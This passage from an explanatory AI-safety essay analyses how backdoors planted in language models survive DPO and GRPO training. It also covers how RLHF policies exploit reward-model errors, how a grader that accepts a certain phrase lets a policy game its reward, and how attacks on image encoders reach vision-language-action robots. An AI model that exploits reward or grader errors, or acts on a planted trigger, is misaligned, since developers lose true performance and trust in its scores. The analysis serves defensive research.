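Clean DPO removed this backdoor but not the one planted by Hu and colleagues, although both studies drew their preference data from the same collection of human judgements about harmful answers. The results probably differ largely because the backdoors trigger different behaviours. Training a model to refuse harmful requests counteracts a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but does little to stop a model from running a download command when someone asks for help setting up software. The studies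 also introduced the poison at different stages and in different amounts, so they don't isolate the cause.

### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

A reward model can receive adversarial inputs even without an attacker. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that raise the reward model's score, much as projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an image that raises a classifier's loss. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

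RLHF limits this search with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

and the best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

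Suppose a model gives a good answer 99.9% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 1. The remaining 0.1% of the time, the model gives a worthless answer that should score 0, but the reward model scores it 5.

| | Worthless answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 5% | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 75% | 4.00 | 0.25 |

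A developer who watched only the score would think the weaker penalty had worked best. Checking the reward model on ordinary answers beforehand wouldn't have helped much, since it was right on 99.9% of them. The penalty restrains optimisation for much the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent avoids going straight to the highest observed reward.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploiting a reward model is part of the policy's training objective, and it rates the risk as high. It rates imitation learning as less risky because a model that copies demonstrations gains nothing by exploiting a reward model. Both ratings are subjective estimates. People can correct the reward model during training, but the policy may find new errors faster than they can fix them.

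Sanderson and colleagues measured an example of this in their PPO experiments, although they planted the reward model's errors. Reversing 5% of its preference pairs made the reward model give higher rewards to harmful answers when prompts contained the trigger. Policies trained with clean SFT hardly exploited this error, but larger policies that retained a trace of the backdoor from SFT did.

A likely reason follows from the formula. If the worthless answer in the example had started with a probability of one in a billion, even at $\beta = 0.5$ its probability would rise only to about three in a million. In practice the policy would never produce it during training, so it would never receive the false reward. Poisoned SFT makes harmful answers common enough for reinforcement to find and strengthen them. An error in a reward model may therefore be harmless with one policy and very harmful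 with another, so a developer who changes the SFT data should test the reward model again.

### Graders that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic grader that checks the final answer or runs tests. GRPO commonly uses such graders. Because this training needs no human preference labels, Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially robust to preference poisoning. They cite one exception, an attack on decentralised training in which untrusted computers supplied some of the answers.

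The grader can still be wrong. Suppose it accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones. If a policy is correct with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

so being correct more often still pays as long as $f$ and $m$ add up to less than 1. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, which cancels the constant $f$ and leaves an average difference of $1 - f - m$ between correct and wrong attempts. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, this difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7. When about half the attempts are correct, the policy then needs roughly twice as many of them for an equally clear signal. If both rates are 50%, the reward says nothing about correctness.

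This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the form of the answer. Suppose the grader accepts any answer ending in a certain phrase, and one wrong answer in a thousand ends that way. Its measured error rate is 0.1%, but a policy that learns the phrase can get full reward for every answer. A grader that errs at random on 20% of answers could be safer to train against. An error rate measured before training therefore isn't enough to judge a grader by.

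A perfect grader may also leave a backdoor in place. Hu and colleagues used clean data for their GRPO tasks, so the trigger never appeared at that stage. Without the trigger, an agent doesn't run the attacker's command, so the grader cannot penalise it. This is probably why GRPO didn't lower the attack's success rate, which was 91.3% before and 92.7% after.

### Robots that use vision-language models

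A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically combine a pretrained image encoder with a pretrained language model, train the result on recorded robot movements, and sometimes improve it with reinforcement learning. OpenVLA, a public model of this kind, uses DINOv2 and SigLIP as its image encoders, so it contains an encoder that lost nearly all its accuracy under small attacks in tests by Belousov and colleagues.

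An attack developed on a public encoder may fail on a robot that uses it if training on movements changed all the encoder's weights. Pulfer and colleagues found such failures after full fine-tuning of DINOv2. An attacker with access to the robot's own weights could use those instead.

A robust encoder would reduce the effect of small changes to the camera image, but it wouldn't protect the whole system. The later layers can turn a small remaining shift in the representation into a large change of movement. Larger changes to the scene, such as a conspicuous printed pattern on a table, exceed the bound the encoder was trained for. The written instruction doesn't pass through the image encoder, so a text trigger like the file paths of Hu and colleagues would still reach the language model.

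These conclusions come from tests on encoders and language models, so they don't predict how often a complete robot would fail. Measuring that requires attacking the whole system throughout each task, with and without the robust encoder, and counting how many tasks the robot completes.
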